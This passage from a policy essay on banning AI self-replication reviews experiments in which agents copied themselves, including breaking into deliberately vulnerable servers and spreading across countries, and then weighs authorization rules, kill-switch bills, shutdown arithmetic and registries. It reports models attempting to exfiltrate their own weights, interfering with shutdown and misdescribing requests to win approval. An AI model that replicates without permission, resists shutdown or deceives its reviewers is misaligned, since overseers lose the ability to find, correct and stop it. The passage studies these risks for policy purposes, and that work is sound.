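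The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

The institute nevertheless considers models unlikely to succeed in real conditions at present. Its tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and outside a test a model would have to complete several of those actions in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, if a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent stages, with only one try at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), even if nobody was looking for it.

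The institute's models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine. Yet much smaller models managed to set up a copy in the Fudan tests, probably because they had their files, start-up programs and destination ready for them.

The institute also describes self-replication as models creating copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so". By that standard, none of the Fudan group's main trials would count. The institute has found no evidence of models trying it spontaneously, but researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Attempts under those conditions are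 evidence of what a model might try, but provide little evidence of whether it would succeed.

### Breaking into the next machine

Air and colleagues, at the non-profit Palisade Research, published a more demanding test in May 2026. The agent had no initial access to the machine that would hold the copy. The researchers told it to break into this server, which they had deliberately made vulnerable, and then set up a model and scaffold there. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments across the project.

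Their headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This is reasonable for measuring ability, since they could avoid some refusals by describing the task differently. But excluding refusals greatly changes several results, as the table's last column shows.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
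| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% (29 of 40) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% (0 of 50) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |

The most striking figure, 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, comes from tests in which the agent installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of Claude, because it had no access to Claude's weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. This is not self-replication under the Fudan definition. Air and colleagues present the figure as an estimate of what open-weight models may manage once they are as capable as Claude, which seems fair.

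The Qwen results do meet the Fudan definition, and some of the copies made further copies. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after the third copy. Such chains are not yet reliable. In a separate experiment, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third, again excluding refusals. If success at each step is independent of the others, a system with one try at each step would complete all three in about one run in a thousand.

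In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the published weights from a public website instead of sending the file it already had. The same model ended up running on a new machine, although no weights had left the old one. A ban that defined replication as moving weights off a server would not cover these runs.

The conditions were still far from those of a real attack. Each server had one simple weakness and no defences, and held login details in a place where real websites rarely keep them. The agent's instructions included the server's address. Every server also had the GPUs and disk space a copy would need, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

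### Has anyone crossed the red line?

The table below compares the conditions. RepliBench contains many tasks, so its entries are general.

| Test | What the agent copied | Where to | On whose instruction | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023 | Another model | A rented server | Researchers | Cloud account |
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | Its own weights and scaffold | The same machine | Researchers | Files, start-up programs, machine |
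| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | Its own weights and scaffold | A separate container on the same server | Researchers | Files, start-up programs, login details, GPU |
| RepliBench, 2025 | No complete copy, only separate steps | Controlled environments | Researchers | Simplified tasks |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | Its own weights, scaffold and prompt | A vulnerable server | Researchers | Files, server's address, GPUs |
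| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models | Qwen's weights and scaffold | A vulnerable server | Researchers | Files, server's address, GPUs |

In every test in the table, people told the AI system to do the work. A few other tests don't tell agents to copy themselves. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked agents to keep a service running and counted any surplus replicas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a version in which an automatic process keeps shutting replicas down.

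The title of the first Fudan paper claims that AI systems have surpassed a "red line". That line may be the Beijing statement's rule against copying without human approval and assistance, which the follow-up quotes. The researchers approved the copying, since they ordered it, but a model that can copy itself when told to could presumably also do so when not told. The claim therefore depends on whether preparing the folder, the start-up programs and the machine counts as assistance. If it does not, both models had the forbidden ability and the title is literally correct. If it does, the trials show only copying with human approval and assistance, which the statement allows.

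The follow-up also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who would forbid any attempt at self-replication, successful or not, because an attempt indicates "unacceptable intent". He considers at least simple attempts relatively easy to define and detect. His rule would treat the Fudan trials, a simple case, as violations even though the intent was the researchers'.

An ordinary script could also have copied the folder and started the two programs, and nobody would have said it crossed a red line. Unlike a script, the models worked out the necessary steps and corrected mistakes as they went. That was a real finding in 2024, when the leading developers were reporting that their models lacked the persistence and problem-solving for such work. But the tests left out most of what makes replication frightening. The systems did not have to obtain a machine, pay for it, hide from its owner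 or steal their own weights, although the last omission matters less for open-weight models.

The Fudan researchers have answers to some of this. In the first paper they say that their task is about as complex as those of OpenAI and DeepMind, and that tests in which a system earns money and rents its own hardware can come later. The comparison with the companies' tasks is fair. It does not show that the models reached the companies' highest risk level, however. The first paper describes OpenAI's critical level as including "self-replication with minimal human instruction", but the follow-up quotes a fuller version, which requires a model to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". No Fudan system had to make a profit or survive in the wild. (The fuller version offers two other routes to the critical level, escaping under current security and doing AI research fully autonomously, and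 the trials did not test those either.)

The follow-up adds that acquiring resources and replicating are separate abilities, since people already give agents access to other machines for convenience, and an agent may come across a password while reading files. This is a good reason not to define replication as requiring theft or purchase. It gives less reason to expect copies to last, because a machine that can run a large model is expensive and its owner may well notice another model running on it.

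On motive, they reply that a malicious person could order a model to replicate, so a model could be dangerous without any motive of its own. That is true, and Air and colleagues make the same point about criminals and state-backed hackers. It also weakens any ban that exempts replication approved by a human, because a criminal who ordered a model to replicate would have approved it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the evidence from two of these projects. They rated the Fudan follow-up as "weakly plausible" evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as "weakly implausible", meaning weak evidence against. Because the two conflicted, they labelled the ability "speculative" overall. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability that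 models can replicate autonomously.

But much of the conflict comes from differing definitions. The Fudan group asked whether a system could copy itself when it had everything it needed, while RepliBench also tests whether it could get those things. A model might well pass the first test and fail the second. The review covers only studies found by August 2025, so it omits the institute's later figures and the Palisade experiments, both of which would strengthen the case that models can replicate themselves.

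Some developers have stopped treating replication as a separate threshold. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category in 2025, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determined whether the company could release it.

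## Should the ban cover only copying without authorization?

Researchers ordered the copying in nearly all the tests just described, so many people would say that nothing forbidden happened. A simple change to the six-word ban would reflect this view: no AI system may make a copy of itself, or cause one to start, unless someone entitled to permit the copy has done so. The Beijing statement's exception for human approval is an early version of this idea.

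Limiting the ban to copying without authorization settles several cases. The invented company whose autoscaler loads 80 replicas every morning chose the autoscaler's settings and pays for the machines, so it has authorized all 80. An operator has also authorized the ten replicas that an agent's 300 requests trigger, as long as they stay within the operator's upper limit. An engineer who tells an agent to deploy a service on the agent's own model has authorized that copy too. But a model that quietly copies itself to a stranger's server breaks the rule immediately, even if nobody gets hurt and California's reporting duty never applies.

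If the ban covers only unauthorized copying, an investigator who finds a copy can check whether the operator has a record of who permitted it. Lawyers are familiar with this kind of rule, since permission can be what distinguishes a guest from a burglar. But the definition then depends entirely on what counts as permission: who can give it, how specific it must be, when it ends, and whether an agent can pass it on.

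### The police sergeant and the database

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), already depends on permission. It sets prison terms of up to ten years for anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access". The leading case on the second phrase is the US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

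Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for a man who had offered him about $5,000. The man was working with the FBI, which had invented the record. Van Buren used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three.

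The majority read authorization as depending on whether a person may access the information at all, whatever their purpose. An employee who may open Folder Y does not violate this law by opening it for a corrupt purpose, but does violate it by opening Folder X, which is off limits to them. The original 1984 statute covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, but Congress later removed the reference to purpose. The majority also worried that the government's broader reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on an office computer, and make guilt depend on how an employer worded its policy.

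Suppose a company gives an agent a login to its GPU cluster, with written instructions to use the cluster only for customers' jobs, and the agent starts a second copy of itself there. Under the *Van Buren* reading of the CFAA, the improper purpose would make no difference, because the agent was allowed to access the cluster. Unauthorized copying would probably often happen this way, because operators give agents wide access to make them useful. A ban that borrowed the CFAA's wording would not cover such copying, so the ban has to require permission for the copy itself as well as for the use of the machine.

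*Van Buren* interprets one statute, so a legislature writing a new one could still make authorization depend on purpose. It would then have to address the justices' concern that liability would depend on how rules are phrased. That concern is more serious for agents than for police officers, because an agent's instructions can run to many pages and change every week, and one careless sentence could make an ordinary subagent illegal.

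In a footnote reprinted by Lawfare, the justices also declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates, or contracts and policies as well. A login check that keeps an agent out of a cluster is clearly a gate. A line in the agent's prompt forbidding it to start copies is harder to classify. It is text, like a policy, but the operator put it there to control a program, and it may not work.

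### Who can give permission?

Nobody in Van Buren's case disputed that the police controlled the database. With AI agents, several parties may claim the right to decide what is authorized, as a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but the users had told the assistant to shop there.

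In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found that the users' permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). She relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case about a company that collected data from Facebook with the users' consent. Wu (2026) explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the company needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, whose servers stored it.

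In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction without deciding whose permission mattered. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon, according to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*. The court left its ruling in place in September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Wu doubts that courts can keep deciding such cases by where the software runs for long, because agents increasingly run on their providers' servers.

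The double requirement in *Power Ventures* is a useful model for replication because a copy also involves more than one person's property. One person has rights over the weights, another owns the machine that will run them, and a third may be giving the AI instructions.

| Case | Developer permits it? | Person giving orders permits it? | Machine's owner permits it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's autoscaler adds replicas of its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
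| A user tells an agent to copy itself everywhere | No, unless the weights are open | Yes | No |
| A thief runs stolen weights on the thief's own servers | No | Yes | Yes |
| A hobbyist tells an open-weight model to copy itself to a second home computer | Yes, by licence | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster tells an open-weight model to keep multiplying on rented servers | Yes, by licence | Yes | Yes, unless the rental terms forbid it |

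If a user's instruction were enough to authorize copying, a criminal could make any copy legitimate by ordering it. A user may have every right to give an agent orders but can't authorize it to use other people's computers. Someone who steals a model's weights can run them but has no right to license them. Both cases would be prohibited under a rule that required permission from the user, the computer's owner and whoever holds the rights to the weights. The rule would still allow copying by an autoscaler or a hobbyist with all three permissions.

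A ban on only unauthorized copying would also not apply to the fraudster. An open-weight licence that lets anyone copy a model gives the developer's permission in advance, even to people the developer would never have chosen. A fraudster who also pays for the servers has all three permissions, though the copying may be just as dangerous as the thief's. A legislature could respond that a copyright licence is not a safety permit, just as buying a car does not give someone a driving licence, but then someone other than the developer would have to issue the permit.

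The Perplexity ruling also points to a gap in any ban modelled on the CFAA. That law applies to "whoever" gains access, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges limited their holding to this statute and these facts, but the same reasoning would apply to a law that punished whoever intentionally made an unauthorized copy. If an agent copied itself without anyone telling it to, no person would have intended the copy, and the agent would not be a person, so nobody would have committed the offence in the case that worries people most. The law would need to make operators responsible for preventing unauthorized copies, and penalize them for carelessness as well as intent.

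### One copy, a budget or a policy

The strictest rule would require a person to approve each copy. The hypothetical company makes about 29,000 running copies of its model a year. At one minute per approval, this would take about 490 hours a year, or twelve working weeks, even though nobody considers these copies dangerous.

A standing policy can instead authorize too much copying. An instruction to keep a service available at all times could permit almost any number of copies. A lenient court might even treat the Fudan group's request that a system keep itself running through a shutdown as permission to copy. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, would support that reading. Wu notes that an agent's authority covers acts "necessary or incidental" to what the principal wants. If a user tells an agent to finish a large job by morning, four extra copies may well look incidental.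 A ban based on authorization should therefore accept only express permission to copy.

An operator could authorize copying in advance by setting a budget, such as up to 120 replicas of a named model on a named cluster until the end of the year. Nobody would need to ask again within those limits. The budget would have to cover copies that an agent causes indirectly, by creating work for an autoscaler, as well as those it starts by command.

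Budgets also suit how ordinary software controls access. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish permission to do a task, such as drafting a financial report, from permission to use a resource, such as a folder or a database. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because a computer can list resources and enforce the limits without interpreting anything. Plain-language limits are easier to write, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and an attacker may trick the model that reads it. South and colleagues would let a language model translate a person's plain instructions into formal rules, which the person then checks.

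The resources relevant to replication include the weights file, the account that can start servers and the number of replicas. An operator that never lets an agent read its own weights doesn't have to rely on how the agent understands the word "copy". This protection is weaker for open-weight models, because an agent can download the published weights instead, as some did in the Palisade experiments.

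### When permission runs out

Permission has to cover running copies as well as making them. If an operator permits five extra copies until 6 p.m. on Friday, making them on Thursday is lawful, but they may still be running after the deadline. A ban that covered only copying would not apply to them, however long they ran. The simplest way to make permission cover running is a lease, which expires unless someone renews it.

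Revoking a permission early is harder. Amazon revoked its permission by letter, and the judge who granted the injunction gave weight to this. But the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes lingering uncertainty over whether a letter or a website's terms of service can make access unauthorized under the CFAA. A replication law could make either one sufficient to revoke permission, but it could not recall the copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

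Current software makes it easy to grant long-lasting permission. South and colleagues point out that OAuth 2.0, the widely used standard for letting one online service use a person's data in another, had to maintain access while the user was offline. This is convenient for a calendar app, but an agent with lasting permission to copy itself could still be using it after the person who granted it has forgotten about it or left the company.

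### Passing permission down

If an agent has permission to start three copies of itself, and each copy inherits that permission and uses it in full, there will be 39 new copies after three rounds (3 + 9 + 27). After ten rounds there will be 88,572, and no agent will have exceeded its permission.

The mistake is to give each copy the same permission as the original agent. If the limit of three copies applied to the whole family, the first agent would use it up and its copies could make no more. A sound rule would therefore let an agent pass on only part of its budget and would count every descendant against the original total. Separate limits on how many subagents an agent may start would add protection.

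South and colleagues describe a way for agents to pass on limits when they work for different people or companies. An agent called Alice asks another, called Bob, to do part of a job, and tells Bob what the user has allowed. Bob replies with a formal version of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a table of transactions. The user or Alice then approves it, and the exchange goes into a log. This seems sensible for accounting data, but Alice should not be able to approve copying, because a chain of agents could then approve each other's copies with no person involved after the first step.

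### Approval that nobody reads

If an engineer receives 400 approval requests in an eight-hour day and needs five minutes to read each one properly, they can read only 96 and must approve the others unread or leave them waiting. South and colleagues call this "prompt fatigue" and suggest asking people only about unusual or sensitive actions, with fixed rules for the rest.

A court could treat every approval click as valid. This rule would be simple, but it would make approval nearly worthless as a safeguard. The court could instead disregard perfunctory approvals, as ControlAI's British draft would when judging whether a system acts independently. Many copies that the operator believed were lawful would then be unlawful, and the status of each would depend on how attentive the engineer had been. It might be fairer to judge the operator's whole procedure. An operator could, for instance, include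 some requests that the engineer should refuse and record how many the engineer approves.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness in automated AI research. Two of the Fudan researchers co-wrote the paper, and its recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The paper starts from the Beijing statement's rule on self-improvement and notes that the criteria for "meaningful human approval" remain unclear.

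They don't supply those criteria. Instead, they recommend safeguards for developers to have in place by the time agents do most of a laboratory's research and engineering. (By their definition, this is when losing its agents would reduce a laboratory's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.) They say developers should fully understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, and should not rely on AI to assess the evidence of safety without a compelling reason to trust it. Developers should also have tools that detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs, even when models try to defeat the tools. One danger Clymer and colleagues have in mind is an agent that uses computing power meant for experiments to replicate itself on new machines.

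Two further recommendations apply by the time agents can rapidly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. Developers should quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that result, and should have security strong enough to stop people and AI systems from stealing model weights.

Under these proposals, a regulator would care less about a signature than about whether the person who signed understood what would run and whether the company could detect anything else that ran. This standard is more demanding and probably better, but it comes from expert discussion, and nobody has shown that a large laboratory can meet it. A company with 30,000 agents can't have people study every request. It could have them study only a few kinds, and requests to copy to a new machine would be a good choice.

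An agent can also get approval from a careful reviewer by misdescribing its request. Suppose it asks for "a larger test environment", an engineer reads the request and agrees, and the agent uses the new server to run a second copy of itself. The engineer approved only a test environment, so the copy is unauthorized whatever the agent intended. Under this test, no one has to prove that the agent meant to deceive, but honest mistakes also become breaches, such as when an agent expects to need one server and its work ends up filling ten. The law could address this by requiring the operator to stop and report the extra copies, and punishing only people who allowed the deception or ignored signs of it.

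### Making permission checkable

Permission is much easier to enforce if the owner of the destination machine can check it before the copy starts. South and colleagues propose a way to do this for agents in general, using extensions of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for verifying identity. The user first logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, a digital document that identifies both the user and the agent. The token can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has revoked it. A service that receives a request from the agent verifies these details before granting access.

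For replication, a cloud company could refuse to start a model for an agent unless the agent's token expressly allowed copying. This would remove much of the guesswork that the law now allows. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's acts can bind its principal if a reasonable outsider would have thought them authorized. If an agent rents a server with its employer's account, it may be fair to make the employer pay the bill because the rental looks authorized. But a ban should not treat a copy as authorized merely because it looked that way.

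If the token and its secret key are stored among the agent's files, a copy of the agent may include both, and a service could mistake the copy for the original. The design allows each agent to have its own identifier, but either the key would need to be stored where the agent can't copy it, or services would need to detect when one identity is being used in two places.

The scheme also depends on the other party to check, which South and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. A server run by a fraudster would skip the check. The identity provider handles every login, so it could compromise people's privacy by tracking what their agents do across many services.

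Later standards for agents were developed mostly for shopping. Wu mentions the Agentic Commerce Protocol, developed by OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, which lets merchants sell to people's agents, and a Shopify system that lets agents complete purchases. Both show that companies will build such checks when they can profit from them. As Wu describes them, neither covers permission to copy the agent.

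### Whose permission protects the public?

The most serious objection to the authorization definition is that it enforces the wishes of whoever gives permission, and those wishes may have little to do with public safety. A developer could authorize its model to spread over rented machines in forty countries and start new copies whenever the model judged them useful. Every copy would be lawful, even if the developer soon lost track of them. An employee who started one extra agent on an office computer against company policy would break the ban without endangering anyone.

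The Perplexity dispute shows how a company can refuse permission to protect its own business. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity claimed that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising. Wu adds that Amazon runs its own agent, which buys things for its customers on other retailers' websites. Amazon may also have had good reasons to object, including security. But a law that made all unauthorized copying an offence would give AI developers similar power over their customers and rivals, whether or not the copying was dangerous.

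Defenders of the definition can reply that the law need not leave authorization to developers. A regulator could let companies authorize routine copies in registered data centres, require a government permit for anything larger, and forbid anyone to authorize a model to spread onto unregistered machines. The forty-country plan would then be illegal even with the developer's consent. The fraudster with an open-weight model would need a permit, and the model's licence would not count as one. Governments would remain a problem, since a state that controls the permits can issue one to its own army or intelligence service.

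This reply is a convincing defense of authorization as a procedure, but it leaves the regulator with the hard decision of which requests to refuse. The concept of authorization doesn't settle that, so the regulator would need a separate test of danger, such as whether anyone could still switch off all the copies.

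## Is copying acceptable if someone can shut down every copy?

A ban could allow copying, whether or not it was authorized, as long as an accountable party can find and stop every copy. The developer that authorized its model to spread across forty countries would break this rule once it lost track of the copies. The employee who started one extra agent against company policy would not break it, provided the company could find the agent and turn it off. Both results match the danger better than those of the authorization test.

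The definition also treats copies the same whether an autoscaler, an engineer or an agent started them, so nobody has to work out which one did. But it requires the operator to show that someone can shut down every copy, including any the operator doesn't know about.

### "Full shutdown" in California

California came close to enacting part of this idea in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training. It also meant stopping the model itself and all its derivatives, including exact copies, if the developer controlled them.

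An earlier draft used the phrase "full shutdown" without defining it, and a marked-up version from the California Legislature shows where "as defined" was added. Companies that publish their models' weights had objected that they could not stop a model running on someone else's computer. Limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control answered this objection, because it would be unreasonable to require developers to shut down copies they can't control.

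SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered only copies the developer controlled, which left out the copies that matter most. If a thief, or the model itself, moved the weights to someone else's server, the developer could still truthfully claim to be capable of a full shutdown while that copy kept running. The bill dealt with stolen weights separately, by requiring developers to secure them and report incidents to the state's attorney general. Those duties make a loss less likely and more visible, but they don't stop a copy that is already running elsewhere.

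Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

### The kill switches of 2026

The idea came back in Washington two years later. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to use it.

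Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer, not the government, would carry out an order under the act, which might begin with restricting users or cutting the model's computing power and go as far as a complete stop. A model could trigger an order by sabotaging a shutdown instruction, gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The reported triggers don't include self-replication, but a model whose developer keeps its weights private would usually have to gain access to them before it could copy itself.

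The bill would cover a system only if training it used more than $100 million of computing and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in January. Yona (2026) doubted that it would pass, or that anyone could shut down a system that had already escaped, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. Another pending bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports.

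In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Under UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), regulations could grant this power for cases where an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure lines to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises.

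Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records Sobel's clause as one of many before the House of Commons on 16 June. The bill evidently reached the House of Lords without it, because in September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power there and said that the government still lacked one. The government rejected the idea within days. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), a spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

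In October ministers added their own clause to the bill, but two critics of the clause describe no power to shut anything down. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and penalize those that don't comply. In *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the bill in late November, Miller complains that the clause only lets the government gather information once an agent has caused an incident through a "loss of oversight or control".

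Both kill-switch proposals cover only systems that people outside the developer can use. Sobel's definition requires a system to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. The American bill covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents that occur in structured tests. A laboratory often runs its newest model internally for weeks before releasing it, and a model that copied itself during that time might fall outside both proposals. SB 1047 was broader in this respect because it covered training.

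### What it takes to stop every copy

To stop every copy, an operator would need a complete list of the copies, a way to reach each one, and authority over the machines that host them. The operator would also have to finish before the copies spread further.

The hypothetical company from the first section can easily list its copies at noon because its autoscaler tracks all 100 replicas. But an inventory omits any copy that nobody recorded, and those copies are the most worrying. A law could treat any running copy missing from the inventory as a violation, so an investigator who found one would not have to prove that the operator was unable to find it. Neither SB 1047 nor Sobel's clause requires an inventory, and the published accounts of the American bill don't mention one. Even a complete inventory would not show the operator when to shut the copies down, and in July 2026 OpenAI took days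 to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

A channel is a way to stop a copy, and it works best if it doesn't depend on the copy's cooperation. An operator can tell an agent to finish up, end the program that runs it, or cut power to the machine. Only the first needs the agent to comply. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though researchers still dispute whether this shows a tendency to keep running or confusion about conflicting instructions. If a channel might be cut off, a lease can help, because the copy stops when the lease expires, even if no one can reach it.

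Authority over the host means that somebody may lawfully stop the copy and that the machine will execute the command. One can be true without the other. For example, a cloud company might have the right to remove a stolen model but not know which customer is running it, while a developer might know where the copy is but have no right to access the server.

How quickly a company must shut down the copies depends on how fast they multiply. The Qwen model that spread between countries in the Palisade experiment made a copy about every 54 minutes. If one surviving copy and all its descendants copied themselves at that pace, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or nine hours. Real chains were far less reliable, but the calculation gives an idea of the time available in a bad case. The American bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, so the company would have to begin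 the shutdown itself, long before an official read the report.

### The arithmetic of a thousand copies

Suppose an operator has 1,000 copies, and the command to stop each one works with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that all of them stop is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy survives.

The table gives the chance of stopping every copy for other numbers.

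| Chance of stopping each copy | All of 100 | All of 1,000 | All of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To be 99 per cent sure of stopping all 1,000 copies, the operator needs a shutdown command that fails only about once in 100,000 attempts. By a common statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is that low takes about 300,000 attempts without a failure. The hypothetical company shuts down about 29,000 replicas a year, so this would take about ten years. Even then, it would have tested only routine shutdowns of replicas it knew about.

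In practice, failures are rarely independent. If all 1,000 copies depend on a single switch that works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of stopping all of them rises to 99.9 per cent, but when the switch fails, every copy keeps running. On average, one copy survives whether the copies share a switch or have separate ones. The operator of an ordinary service would probably prefer separate switches, because stopping 999 copies out of 1,000 solves most of the problem. With a system that can replicate, the chance of having any survivor matters much more, because one copy may be enough to produce more.

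The simplest improvement is to add a second method that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If the operator's command and the cloud company's power switch each miss one copy in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss any given copy only one time in a million. All 1,000 copies would then stop 99.9 per cent of the time. A law can't sensibly demand certainty, but it could require two independent methods, a time limit and regular drills, like the emergency exercises in Sobel's clause.

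### Registries, identifiers and cloud companies

A national registry would help a regulator find copies whose operator had disappeared, gone bankrupt, or lied. The Beijing statement proposed registering models and training runs, but neither would show where a model was running. Registering every replica would go too far, since even the small hypothetical company would file 29,000 entries a year. A registry could instead list each deployment's model, the clusters it may run on, the maximum number of copies, and a contact who can be reached by phone at night.

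*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, its own identifier, just as each Boeing 747 has its own registration. Anyone who dealt with the instance could look up information about it. The proposal is partly meant to help people find out whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. If a hospital noticed an unfamiliar agent making thousands of requests to its booking system, it could use the identifier to find the operator in minutes.

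A copy that somebody meant to hide would carry no identifier, or a stolen one. Banks, websites and cloud companies could still hinder it by refusing to deal with agents that lack identifiers. Interim guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dated August 2026, calls for each agent to have a unique identity, separate from those of human users, and for organisations to be able to halt agents immediately, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The guidance is not legally binding, and it helps an organisation control its own agents more than find anyone else's.

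Cloud companies could add the most, because they own the machines. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to know who their customers were and be able to shut down any resources being used to train an advanced model. A law on replication would have to extend this to running a model, which is harder to notice because it takes much less computing power. A cloud company can usually tell who rents a machine but not which model is on it. To find out, it would have to inspect its customers' work, which many of them would hate, or trust what they declared. Rules for cloud companies would also miss models that run on home computers, as the small Qwen model from the Fudan tests could.

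### Copies that are hard to reach

The hypothetical company has 24 stored files of weights in addition to its running replicas. A switch that ends running programs does not affect these files, and anyone with access could load one an hour later. But the company may not be allowed to delete them, because the American bill would require a developer to preserve the weights after a shutdown, presumably so that investigators could study them. For a dormant backup, "stopping" should therefore mean keeping anyone from starting it. The company could encrypt the backups and store the keys elsewhere under the control of a few people. If it later wanted to get rid of the backups, it could destroy every copy of the keys, which would make all the backups unusable at once, including any on offline tapes.

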